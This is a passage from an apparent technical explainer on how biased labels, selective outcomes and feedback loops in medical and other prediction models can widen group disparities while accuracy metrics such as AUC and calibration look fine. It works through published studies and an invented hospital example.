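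Chang and colleagues also proved that undertesting produces no gap if both groups have the same mix of characteristics and patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in either group, because the model then cannot tell the groups apart. In the infection example, such a model would predict a 6 percent risk for everyone (120 infections found in 2,000 patients), too low by the same amount for both groups. Chang and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, since patient data usually contain stand-ins for group membership, like the district in the invented hospital.

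A small gap in AUC is weak reassurance, because group B's predicted risks could still all fall below the threshold for a test.

Chang and colleagues found a testing gap in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database of patient records from a Boston hospital. They compared about 338,000 admissions of white patients with about 80,000 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get most of the common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and the blood cultures that help define sepsis. These raw rates establish disparate censorship, but establishing undertesting would require comparing patients at equal risk.

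Data from people tested regardless of symptoms avoid the problem. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, built a diabetes model from a US health survey that gives participants a blood test and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them. They counted people as having diabetes if either the test or a past diagnosis indicated it. They warn that the model could have underestimated risk in groups that see doctors less if they had used only the question about diagnosis.

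### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

Some outcomes are missing because a decision prevented them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a bank never sees how a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a college never sees how a rejected student would have performed.

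The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, and the judge may have chosen them based on information that isn't in their files. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge releases only the one whose family and employer came to court. He returns for his hearing. A model trained only on the files learns that defendants with this record are safe to release, so it rates the other man as safe too.

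To get round this, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The evaluator has the model rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk, removes the 20 riskiest, and compares the number of the remaining 70 who failed to return with the number among the strict judge's 70. The comparison is fair if cases reach the judges more or less at random. The method still can't test the model on the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

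De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often cannot make up for missing outcomes, even if the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. These corrections typically give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. If judges detain everyone of a certain kind, there are no similar released defendants to weight, just as the invented hospital had no treated patients among the severely ill in group B. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the cases on which experts consistently agree to supply some of the missing labels. This is reasonable where the agreement rests on knowledge, but if the experts share a prejudice, the added labels will reflect it.

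According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, Ben-Michael and colleagues have since developed more rigorous ways to use data collected under an old system to estimate how a new one would perform. They demonstrated these methods in a criminal justice setting.

When a bank's fraud model flags an application for a new account, the bank blocks it, and nobody learns whether the applicant was honest. Labeling the blocked application as fraud in the next model's training data is worse than leaving the label blank, but it is common practice, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022).

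Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 1 percent of them fraudulent, and its model wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants. Pombal and colleagues use both figures, and 5 percent is the usual limit at banks. The model blocks 495 honest applicants, and the bank records their applications as fraud. It also correctly labels all 100 real frauds, either because the model blocked them or because the fraud came to light later. The bank's records for that period therefore contain 595 applications labeled as fraud, 83 percent of them from honest applicants.

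Pombal and colleagues simulated the practice on more than 500,000 real applications submitted to a large retail bank over eight months. They retrained the model over four rounds, one month apart, and each time set the threshold to give a 5 percent false positive rate on the recorded labels. Measured against the true labels, the false positive rate among older applicants rose from 8 percent in the first round to 30 percent in the last. A bank would not notice this rise, because it would count the honest applicants it blocked as correctly caught fraudsters.

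The gap between older and younger applicants also widened, and it still tended to widen when the researchers set a separate threshold for each age group to equalize the recorded false positive rates. That remedy relies on the same wrong labels. Discarding older training data seemed to bring the recorded rate closer to the true one, but also to widen the gap between the age groups.

### Cost in place of illness

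A label can be complete and accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of poor health. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help.

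The score predicted cost equally well for both groups. Coots and colleagues note that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients, a difference of 26 percent.

An examiner who compared only total spending would have missed this, because the hospital's Black patients cost more on average than its white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, which works out to roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues also report that Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits.

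To measure the size of the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in this simulation, which did not use a new model. The researchers also estimated that training the algorithm to predict an index combining health and cost would direct more help to Black patients. Coots and colleagues take this as evidence that a careful choice of label can fix such bias.

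Even a direct count of illnesses would be a proxy label here. The programme is meant for the patients who would gain most from it, so health systems want to predict treatment benefit. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most, but some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse.

Adding more data to a model does not fix a bad label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widespread view that developers should use all the data they have because useless data do no harm. For example, distance from the nearest clinic might help predict cost, since people who live far away see doctors less. Including it would then improve the model's measured accuracy but lower the scores of distant patients who are just as ill as those living nearby.

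*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covers one algorithm at one academic centre. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the algorithm typical of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million Americans a year, and Coots and colleagues describe similar concerns about other scores. The Framingham score for heart risk predicted coronary disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Black Americans also have shorter lives on average, partly because of poverty and where they live, which screening cannot change, so a lung cancer model that predicts the years of life gained from screening may give Black smokers lower scores.

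Seven years after the study, hospitals know about the problem but are not necessarily checking for it. Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. He advises hospitals to audit a product for equity before buying it.

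### When discrimination in the data helps the group

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a model trained on discriminatory decisions can favour the group the decision-maker discriminated against, and that the more biased the decision-maker was, the more the model may favour that group.

In a hypothetical hiring example, applicants from groups A and B look identical on paper. At interview, a third of each group seem strong, a third middling and a third weak, and their chances of doing the job well are 80, 50 and 20 percent respectively. The average is 50 percent in both groups. Managers hire the strong and middling applicants from group A but only the strong ones from group B, and nobody records the interview results. What a model then learns about the two groups depends on how its developer handles the rejected applicants.

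| What the developer trains the model to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only the people hired | 65% | 80% |
| Success, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 43% | 27% |
| Whether the managers hired the applicant | 67% | 33% |

With the data in the top row, the model favors group B because the few people from B whom the managers selected were unusually good. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It requires that outcomes exist only for the people selected, and that the decision-maker held one group to a different standard and used information missing from the data. The recorded outcomes must also be correct, and the developer must leave out everyone who lacks an outcome. In the two lower rows, the developer fills in the missing outcomes or copies the managers' decisions, and the model reproduces the managers' bias.

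The same effect runs in the opposite direction in police searches. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so a model trained on the results rates Black pedestrians as lower risk than it would if the officers were unbiased. Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, deleting some of the searches to create different degrees of bias. As the bias against Black people rose, the model that predicted contraband among those searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there.

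This is a strong objection to the slogan "bias in, bias out", and it applies directly to undertesting. In the version of the infection example where doctors tested only the most obvious cases in group B, a developer who records untested patients as healthy gets infection rates of 9 percent for group A and 6 percent for group B. A developer who leaves those patients out gets 11 percent for A and 15 percent for B. The true rates are equal, but group B appears to have a lower or higher rate than group A depending on how the developer handles untested patients.

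Predictions that favour a group can still be inaccurate. In the hiring example, the model overestimates applicants from group A by 15 points and those from group B by 30. Bias reversal can also disappear if the developer removes the group variable and the other data only partly reveal who belongs to which group. It offers no protection where past care changed the outcome itself, as it did with survival in the invented hospital, because the bias then affects the label itself as well as who has one.

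Patients from a group that looks healthier in the data can also receive less care. In the data behind an American Heart Association score for patients in hospital with heart failure, Black patients died less often than others. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients who reached specialist care may have been those with better access to doctors, and so healthier to begin with. If a hospital gives intensive care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, those with low scores are less likely to receive it. Coots and colleagues warn against using the score at hospitals that mainly serve poor patients, where Black patients may be sicker than the ones in the data.

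### What would confirm each fault

An examiner cannot settle these questions with the original records alone, because a real difference in health could produce the same figures, as with the survival gap in the invented hospital. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends comparing the label with other measures of health, having experts review a portion of the records in detail, or running a study designed for the purpose. The choice depends on the suspected fault.

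| Fault | Sign in the data | Likely direction of the error | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertesting, with untested patients recorded as healthy | One group gets fewer tests at equal severity, and its tests come back positive at least as often | Risk too low for the less tested group | Testing a random sample of both groups, whatever their symptoms |
| Selective labels, with the people turned down left out | No outcomes for anyone rejected or detained, and different approval rates at equal qualifications | Too favourable to the group that faced the higher bar, if decision-makers knew things the data omit | Outcomes from the most lenient decision-makers, or from applicants approved at random |
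| Selective labels, with the people turned down entered as bad outcomes | Labels for events that could not have happened, such as fraud on an account that never opened | Too harsh on the group turned down more often | Letting through a random sample of the cases that the model would block |
| Proxy label | At equal scores, one group is worse off on other measures of the thing that matters | Need too low for the group in which the same need produces less of the proxy, such as less spending | Checking scores against diagnoses, blood tests or expert review of the records |

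## Predicting what the first deployment will do to patients and to the accuracy figures

Before a hospital that has checked its labels lets the model guide care, an examiner can often predict which patients will gain and which will lose, using the rule that turns a score into a treatment, what doctors did before, and how much the treatment helps. The model's accuracy on past records matters less than any of these.

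### One score, two opposite uses

The surgeon Ewen Harrison described a hypothetical case in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital has a tool that predicts who will recover poorly from a knee replacement, and its doctors plan to give those patients intensive rehabilitation. But rehabilitation places are scarce and expensive, so the hospital reserves them for the patients with the best predicted recovery. Patients with a poor score get fewer physiotherapy sessions and stay in pain for longer, which makes the tool's predictions seem accurate.

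The tool would have looked less accurate under the original plan, because extra physiotherapy would have helped some patients with poor scores to recover well, and each of them would have counted as a mistaken prediction. The same scores therefore tend to be self-defeating when patients at high risk get more care, and self-fulfilling when patients with a good prognosis get it. Both tendencies depend on the care working, and they reverse if it does harm.

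Neither plan accounts for treatment benefit. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but a patient who has already had a transplant may benefit despite a high risk, so no single cut-off on the risk of death is right for both.

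### The invented hospital switches on its model

Suppose the invented hospital adopts the rule "treat if predicted survival is at least 40 percent" and every doctor follows it. The predictions are 52 percent for group A and 32 percent for group B, so everyone in A now gets treatment and nobody in B does. In the last column of the table, the hospital instead uses the same scores to treat everyone with predicted survival below 40 percent and leaves other patients' care unchanged.

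| | Before the model | Treat only at 40% or above | Treat everyone below 40%, others as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A treated | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Group B treated | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Group A survival | 52% | 60% | 52% |
| Group B survival | 32% | 20% | 60% |
| Deaths among 2,000 patients | 1,160 | 1,200 | 880 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Under the first rule, 200 more patients in group A get treatment, which saves 80 lives, and 300 fewer in group B get it, which causes 120 more deaths. Total deaths rise by 40, and the survival gap between the groups doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points.

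The AUC rises too. The model's only input is a patient's group, so it ranks everyone in A above everyone in B and gives patients in the same group the same score. If we pair a random survivor with a random patient who died, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks the survivor higher, counting a tie as half. Before deployment, the survivor came from A and the other patient from B in 36 percent of pairs, and both came from the same group in 48 percent, so the AUC was 36 + 24 = 60 percent. After deployment, those figures are 50 and 42 percent, so the AUC is 50 + 21 = 71 percent. The AUC rose without any improvement to the model, because group membership now determines who gets treated and therefore better predicts who dies.

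With the other rule, 280 fewer patients die and the AUC drops to 0.46, which is worse than chance. The hospital also treats 700 more patients, so this is not a comparison of equal budgets. A manager who chose between the two deployments by AUC would keep the harmful one.

Total deaths can also mislead. Suppose the hospital can still treat 1,100 patients, but it now treats everyone in group A and gives the remaining 100 places to group B. Survival is then 60 percent in group A and 24 percent in group B. Total deaths stay at 1,160 because treatment raises each treated patient's chance of survival by the same 40 percentage points, but 80 more people die in group B and 80 fewer in group A.

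### How a harmful model can keep its accuracy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases do not depend on specially chosen numbers. The theorem in the 2025 version of their paper concerns a model that uses one feature with two possible values, such as a fast- or slow-growing tumour. Doctors treat a patient if the predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack.

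They call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call a model, together with its threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is a narrower meaning than the usual one, chosen because a hospital can measure it. With survival as the outcome, the two definitions are:

harmful to a group: survival in the group after deployment < survival in the group before

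self-fulfilling: AUC after deployment ≥ AUC before

The theorem assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that the new rule treats one kind of patient and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Deployment then changes the care of only one kind of patient, so any change in the AUC must come from those patients.

The paper's example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects and experts advise using less of it, a medical centre reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy (van Amsterdam and colleagues cite a 1966 study for this), so the centre now treats the patients whose tumours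 respond less well.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours live six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast tumours, 50 live six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. When everyone has radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.60. When the new rule withholds it from patients with fast tumours, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.70.

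The same reasoning leads to a conclusion for every combination of rule, past policy and change in AUC. The last column of the table below is not in the original, but it follows from the other columns.

| The new rule treats patients with | Doctors used to treat | AUC after deployment | Deployment was | For patients whose care changed, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good predicted outcome | Everyone | Higher | Harmful | Helps |
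| A good predicted outcome | Everyone | Lower | Beneficial | Hurts |
| A good predicted outcome | No one | Higher | Beneficial | Helps |
| A good predicted outcome | No one | Lower | Harmful | Hurts |
| A high predicted risk | Everyone | Higher | Beneficial | Hurts |
| A high predicted risk | Everyone | Lower | Harmful | Helps |
| A high predicted risk | No one | Higher | Harmful | Hurts |
| A high predicted risk | No one | Lower | Beneficial | Helps |

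Most treatments in use help on average, so the four "helps" rows matter most in practice. In those rows, the AUC rises whenever the rule gives treatment to patients with a good prognosis and falls whenever it gives treatment to patients at high risk. Whether anyone is harmed depends only on whether the rule took treatment away or added it. An examiner who is confident that the treatment works therefore can't tell from the AUC whether the rule caused harm, and should ask what doctors did before deployment.

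The table doesn't include the model's accuracy on past data. A model with a high AUC is as capable of causing this harm as one with a low AUC, and testing the model on another hospital's records doesn't change that. According to *From algorithms to action*, guidelines on validating prediction models do not protect against a model that is accurate in testing but harmful in use. The checklist that the American Joint Committee on Cancer uses to endorse risk models doesn't either.

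To find out whether the problem needs extreme conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many combinations of values in a standard formula:

log-odds of the outcome = β0 + βx·x + βt·t + βxt·x·t

Here x is the patient's feature, t is 1 with treatment and 0 without, βt measures the treatment's effect, and βxt lets that effect differ between the two kinds of patient. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at moderate treatment effects, even when both kinds of patient benefited about equally. They also appeared when treatment helped one kind and hurt the other. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. These calculations use no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise in ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

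The table doesn't strictly apply to the invented hospital, where doctors had treated some patients in each group and deployment changed the care of both. Its top row happens to be correct there, because total deaths rose. But suppose doctors had treated 50 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, so that the model predicted 40 percent survival for group A and 24 percent for group B. The same rule would cut total deaths from 1,360 to 1,200 but add 40 deaths in group B, and the AUC would rise from 0.59 to 0.71. When doctors have treated some patients in each group, a deployment can help patients on average and harm one group, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

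Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to work out afterwards whether a hospital that skipped a proper evaluation probably did harm. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models, and they regard a randomised trial of access to the model as the best evidence.

### Why a model that stays calibrated has changed nothing in its label

Calibration behaves differently from the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each kind of patient, either treatment didn't change or treatment makes no difference to the outcome. The reason is visible in the invented hospital, where

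change in a group's survival = change in the share treated × treatment benefit

For group A, this is 20 percent of 40 points, so the rate rises 8 points, from the 52 percent the model predicted to the 60 percent the hospital now observes. For group B, it is 30 percent of 40 points, so the rate falls 12 points, from a predicted 32 percent to an observed 20 percent. The old predictions could still be right only if one of the two factors in each product were zero.

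Perfect calibration after deployment is therefore a bad sign for a model that was supposed to improve survival. Poor calibration is harder to interpret. The rule that saved 280 lives also made the predictions inaccurate, since the model gave group B a 32 percent chance of survival and 60 percent survived.

Predicted and observed survival have to be compared separately for each group. In the version with 1,100 treatments, both average 42 percent, so a check on the overall average would pass even though group A did 8 points better than predicted and group B did 8 points worse.

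Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This holds for decisions meant to change the labelled outcome, but not always for other decisions. If a prediction of death leads a doctor to arrange better pain relief, survival may not change, so the model stays calibrated even though the patient is better off.

### Whether predictions change care

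All of this assumes that doctors act on the scores. The clearest evidence that they do comes from *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A model read each patient's heart tracing, and physicians in the intervention group received a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the intervention group and 4.3 percent of the control group had died. Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk tracings, who also got more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. By acting on the warnings, physicians prevented some of the deaths the model had predicted, as intended.

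Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that any prediction model that ignores cause and effect "may be futile at best". The heart-tracing trial supports their objection, because its warnings went to physicians who could respond by providing more care. The trial does not support it for models that hospitals use to ration treatment.

Without a control group, a model that helps doctors prevent the events it predicts could appear inaccurate. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors responding to alerts from a published hospital model. When the model flagged an untreated patient, the simulation added a treatment with some probability. If that patient had suffered the predicted event, the simulation also removed the event with some probability. As both probabilities approached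 1, the measured AUC dropped sharply, though the model's real predictive ability did not change. A hospital that saw such a drop could withdraw a model that works. Fybish and Susnjak add that clinicians may lose trust in a model if the events it predicts repeatedly don't happen.

Observational results agree with the trial but are less certain. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26 percent fewer unanticipated deaths on one ward after the ward adopted an early-warning tool, but the comparison was not randomised. Alerts can also prompt different kinds of response. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes a deployment in which patients received more monitoring and more of some treatments after high-risk alerts. Doctors also recorded resuscitation wishes much more often for homeless patients,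 which could lead to more treatment or less.

### Mortality alerts in cancer clinics

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a programme that used predicted risk of death to prompt clinicians to talk with patients about their illness and what mattered to them. The trial covered 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics, which joined the programme in a random order. An algorithm estimated each patient's chance of dying within 180 days, and a chance of 10 percent or more counted as high risk. Clinicians received weekly lists of their high-risk patients, a text message on the morning of each appointment, and emails comparing them with their colleagues.

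Clinicians recorded such conversations at 3.4 percent of appointments with high-risk patients before the programme and 13.5 percent during it. After adjustment for clinic and period, the odds rose 2.6-fold. Among patients below the threshold, the rate also rose, from 0.9 to 3.0 percent of appointments. The emails covered all patients, so the change cannot be attributed to the predictions alone.

The effect was larger for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Their rate rose from 0.9 to 5.2 percent of appointments, while the rate for all patients rose from 1.3 to 4.4 percent. In this case, at least, the mortality prediction did not leave a disadvantaged group further behind. Manz and colleagues suggest that the programme may have counteracted clinicians' biases, but they did not test that explanation.

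Treatment also changed. Among patients who died, the share who had chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent. Hospital deaths, intensive-care admissions and hospice enrolment did not differ clearly. Manz and colleagues regard the drop in late chemotherapy as a reduction in low-value care, and it probably was, but they did not report whether the programme affected survival. Only 35 percent of the high-risk patients had died by the end of follow-up, and although a conversation does little harm to the other 65 percent, withholding treatment at the same threshold could harm them greatly.

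A later trial, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), did compare survival, among 562 people with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee. A points score based on national guidelines, rather than a trained model, identified patients for palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress and can accompany cancer treatment. At the intervention clinics, a nurse offered a visit unless the patient's clinician opted out. Visits rose from 8 percent of patients to 44 percent, and late drug treatment fell from 16 to 6.5 percent of those who died. About a third of patients in each arm died within 24 weeks, with no difference in survival, so a mortality model used this way could stay calibrated while care changed greatly. The trial also found no improvement in quality of life, though many patients did not complete the follow-up survey.

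### What happens when doctors follow the rule only sometimes

In the Tennessee trial, clinicians let the default referral stand for about 90 percent of patients. A prediction that doesn't trigger a default action may change very little. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 oncologists estimated how long three fictional lung cancer patients would live, then saw an algorithm's prediction. The share of accurate estimates rose about 21 percentage points from 55 percent, but the doctors recommended palliative care and planning conversations about as often as before. Choices about fictional patients in an online survey are weak evidence of what happens on a ward. Still, an examiner should find out whether staff only see the score or must actively override a default.

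Partial compliance in the invented hospital reduces the effect. If doctors follow the rule for half of each group and treat the rest as before, the survival gap grows to 30 points instead of 40, and deaths rise to 1,180. Selective compliance can be worse than full compliance. If doctors stop treating group B because of a poor prediction but do not treat any more of group A, survival is 52 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and 1,280 patients die.

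### Patients whom the alert misses

When a high score brings help, patients whose scores are too low may miss out. Teeple, Chivers and colleagues used records of 41,327 patients at three urban hospitals to study a model meant to prompt palliative care consultations (*Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk model*, 2023). Among patients who died within six months, the share the model missed was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, younger patients, people on Medicaid and people from poorer areas.

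The usual accuracy figures showed little sign of a problem. AUC and calibration did not differ consistently between groups, and the share of correct predictions was higher for Black patients because the model raised fewer false alarms about them. Teeple and colleagues suggest age as a possible reason, since being younger strongly lowered a patient's predicted risk and the Black patients were younger on average.

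An invented example shows how a calibrated model can do this. Suppose it flags anyone whose risk of death is 30 percent or more. One group has 100 patients at 40 percent risk and 100 at 10 percent, so 50 die and the model misses 10 of them, or 20 percent. A younger group has 50 patients at 40 percent risk and 150 at 10 percent, so 35 die and the model misses 15, or 43 percent. The predicted risks are accurate in both groups, but dying patients in the younger group are about twice as likely to go without a consultation.

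Whether a missed patient is worse off again depends on how the score is used. Here, flagged patients are offered support, so those who are missed lose that chance. If doctors instead took a flag to mean that treatment was futile, being missed could save a patient's life.

Piscitello, Schell and Schenker warn in *Equity in using artificial intelligence mortality predictions to target goals of care* that when a hospital uses scores to decide whose wishes to document, severely ill patients without a score may miss out. Those patients were more likely to be non-White and to have Medicaid. An audit that includes only patients with scores would leave them out.

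### Beyond two kinds of patient and one deployment

Real models use many features, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They also leave open what happens to groups that are not among the model's inputs. In the invented hospital, the model that used district instead of group predicted 50 percent survival in the north and 34 percent in the south, so under the 40 percent rule only the north would get treatment. Survival would then be 56 percent in group A and 24 percent in group B, widening the gap from 20 to 32 points. All 100 members of group A in the south would also go untreated, though about 80 of them would have been treated before deployment.

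The theorem also covers only a single deployment, with no retraining. After a year under the original rule, the invented hospital's newest records would show 60 percent survival in group A and 20 percent in group B, with no treated patients from group B.

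## Working out whether retraining widens or narrows the gap

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* follows an imagined group of patients through one retraining. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood, only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival, because the treatment uses scarce resources and can cause serious complications. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital therefore does not give such patients ECMO, and they die. The model retrained on those years predicts 0 percent. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out, because none of these patients received it.

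The invented hospital gets stuck in the same way. A model retrained on records from the first year under the 40 percent rule predicts 60 percent survival for group A and 20 percent for group B. The hospital therefore treats the same people again, the next year's records look the same, and further retraining leaves the gap at 40 points. The new predictions are also perfectly calibrated in both groups, unlike the first model's after deployment, so a hospital that retrained to fix the calibration would think it had succeeded.

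The opposite rule, which treats everyone whose predicted survival is below 40 percent and leaves other patients' care unchanged, also fails, because group B repeatedly gains and loses treatment. After a successful first year, the retrained model predicts 60 percent survival for group B, so nobody falls below the threshold and doctors go back to treating 30 percent of the group. Survival drops to 32 percent, the next model predicts 32 percent, and doctors treat the whole group again. Annual deaths alternate between 880 and 1,160. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When a score already guides interventions, a new score fitted to the resulting records becomes miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. Here, group B's survival was 60 percent only while doctors were using the old score to decide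 whom to treat.

### Which link the decisions change

An examiner needs to know what the decisions change before asking whether a loop will widen a gap. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five possibilities in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Possible fault in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | Some people are missing |
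| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | The data are accurate, but past decisions have made people unequal |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | The inputs misrepresent some people |
| Model | Which labelled cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Some people's labels are missing |
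| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | The label partly reflects the decision |

The ECMO patients and the invented hospital are both in outcome loops, because treatment changes survival. Pagan and colleagues list only one of the 24 papers they reviewed under outcome loops. These loops need a different remedy from model loops. A lender can repair a model loop by finding out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but the invented hospital already has a survival label for every patient, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

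Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it, as Pagan and colleagues showed in toy simulations of an online platform. In one, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced accurate new data on what those users clicked, and the error gradually disappeared. In another, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users.

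Engineers call a feedback loop positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it dampens one, but other writers use the same words to mean good and bad. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles and, if so, whether the state it settles into is acceptable.

### How strongly care follows the prediction

Few hospitals treat everyone on one side of a threshold and nobody on the other. Suppose instead that doctors in the invented hospital treat a larger share of a group when its predicted survival is higher:

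share treated = 0.55 ± 0.25 + k × (predicted survival − 0.42)

The 0.55 is the average of the two old treatment rates (80 and 30 percent), and 0.42 is the old average survival. The 0.25, added for group A and subtracted for group B, represents lasting bias, the inequality that doctors would maintain whatever the model predicted. k measures how strongly doctors respond to the model. With k = 1, if a prediction is 10 points lower, 10 fewer patients in every 100 get treatment. The share of patients treated can't go below 0 or above 1. The hospital retrains the model every year on the latest year's records.

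Survival in each group is 20 percent plus 40 points times the share treated. Subtracting group B's survival from group A's gives, as long as neither share reaches its limit,

next gap = gap due to lasting bias + 0.4k × current gap

The gap due to lasting bias is the original 20 points, or zero if the bias has ended. The feedback factor, 0.4k, is the treatment benefit multiplied by the strength of the doctors' response.

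| Lasting bias | k | Feedback factor | Survival gap at the start and in the next three years, in points | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.4 | 20, 28, 31, 32 | 33 |
| No | 1 | 0.4 | 20, 8, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 3 | 1.2 | 20, 40, 40, 40 | 40 |
| No | 3 | 1.2 | 20, 24, 29, 35 | 40 |
| Yes | −1 | −0.4 | 20, 12, 15, 14 | 14 |

In the first row, each year's increase is 0.4 times the previous one, so the gap levels off at 20 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 33 points. Lasting bias alone would have kept it at 20, so the other 13 come from the model. Deaths in group B rise from 680 to 747 a year and deaths in group A fall by the same number, so the total stays at 1,160.

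If the doctors themselves are no longer biased, the gap fades under the same model, to 8 points in the first year and 3 in the second. The model still does some harm, because it was trained on the old records and reproduces part of their inequality. Without it, the gap would have vanished in the first year.

With k = 3, the old difference in the records is enough to make the gap grow to its 40-point limit, even though the doctors are no longer biased. If the model had started by predicting 42 percent for both groups, retraining would have left it there, but even a one-point gap would grow by a fifth each year. Two hospitals with identical doctors and patients could therefore end up treating group B very differently because of what their previous doctors did.

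In the last row, doctors give more treatment to a group with a worse prediction. This narrows the gap but cannot close it while the lasting bias remains, because the extra treatment shrinks as group B's survival improves.

An examiner therefore needs to estimate both the inequality that would remain without the model and the feedback factor. The factor is larger for treatments that work better, so loops around the treatments that save the most lives are the most likely to keep widening the gap. If treatment added only 10 percentage points to survival, k = 3 would give a factor of 0.3, and the gap would fade if no lasting bias sustained it.

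### The general condition for settling

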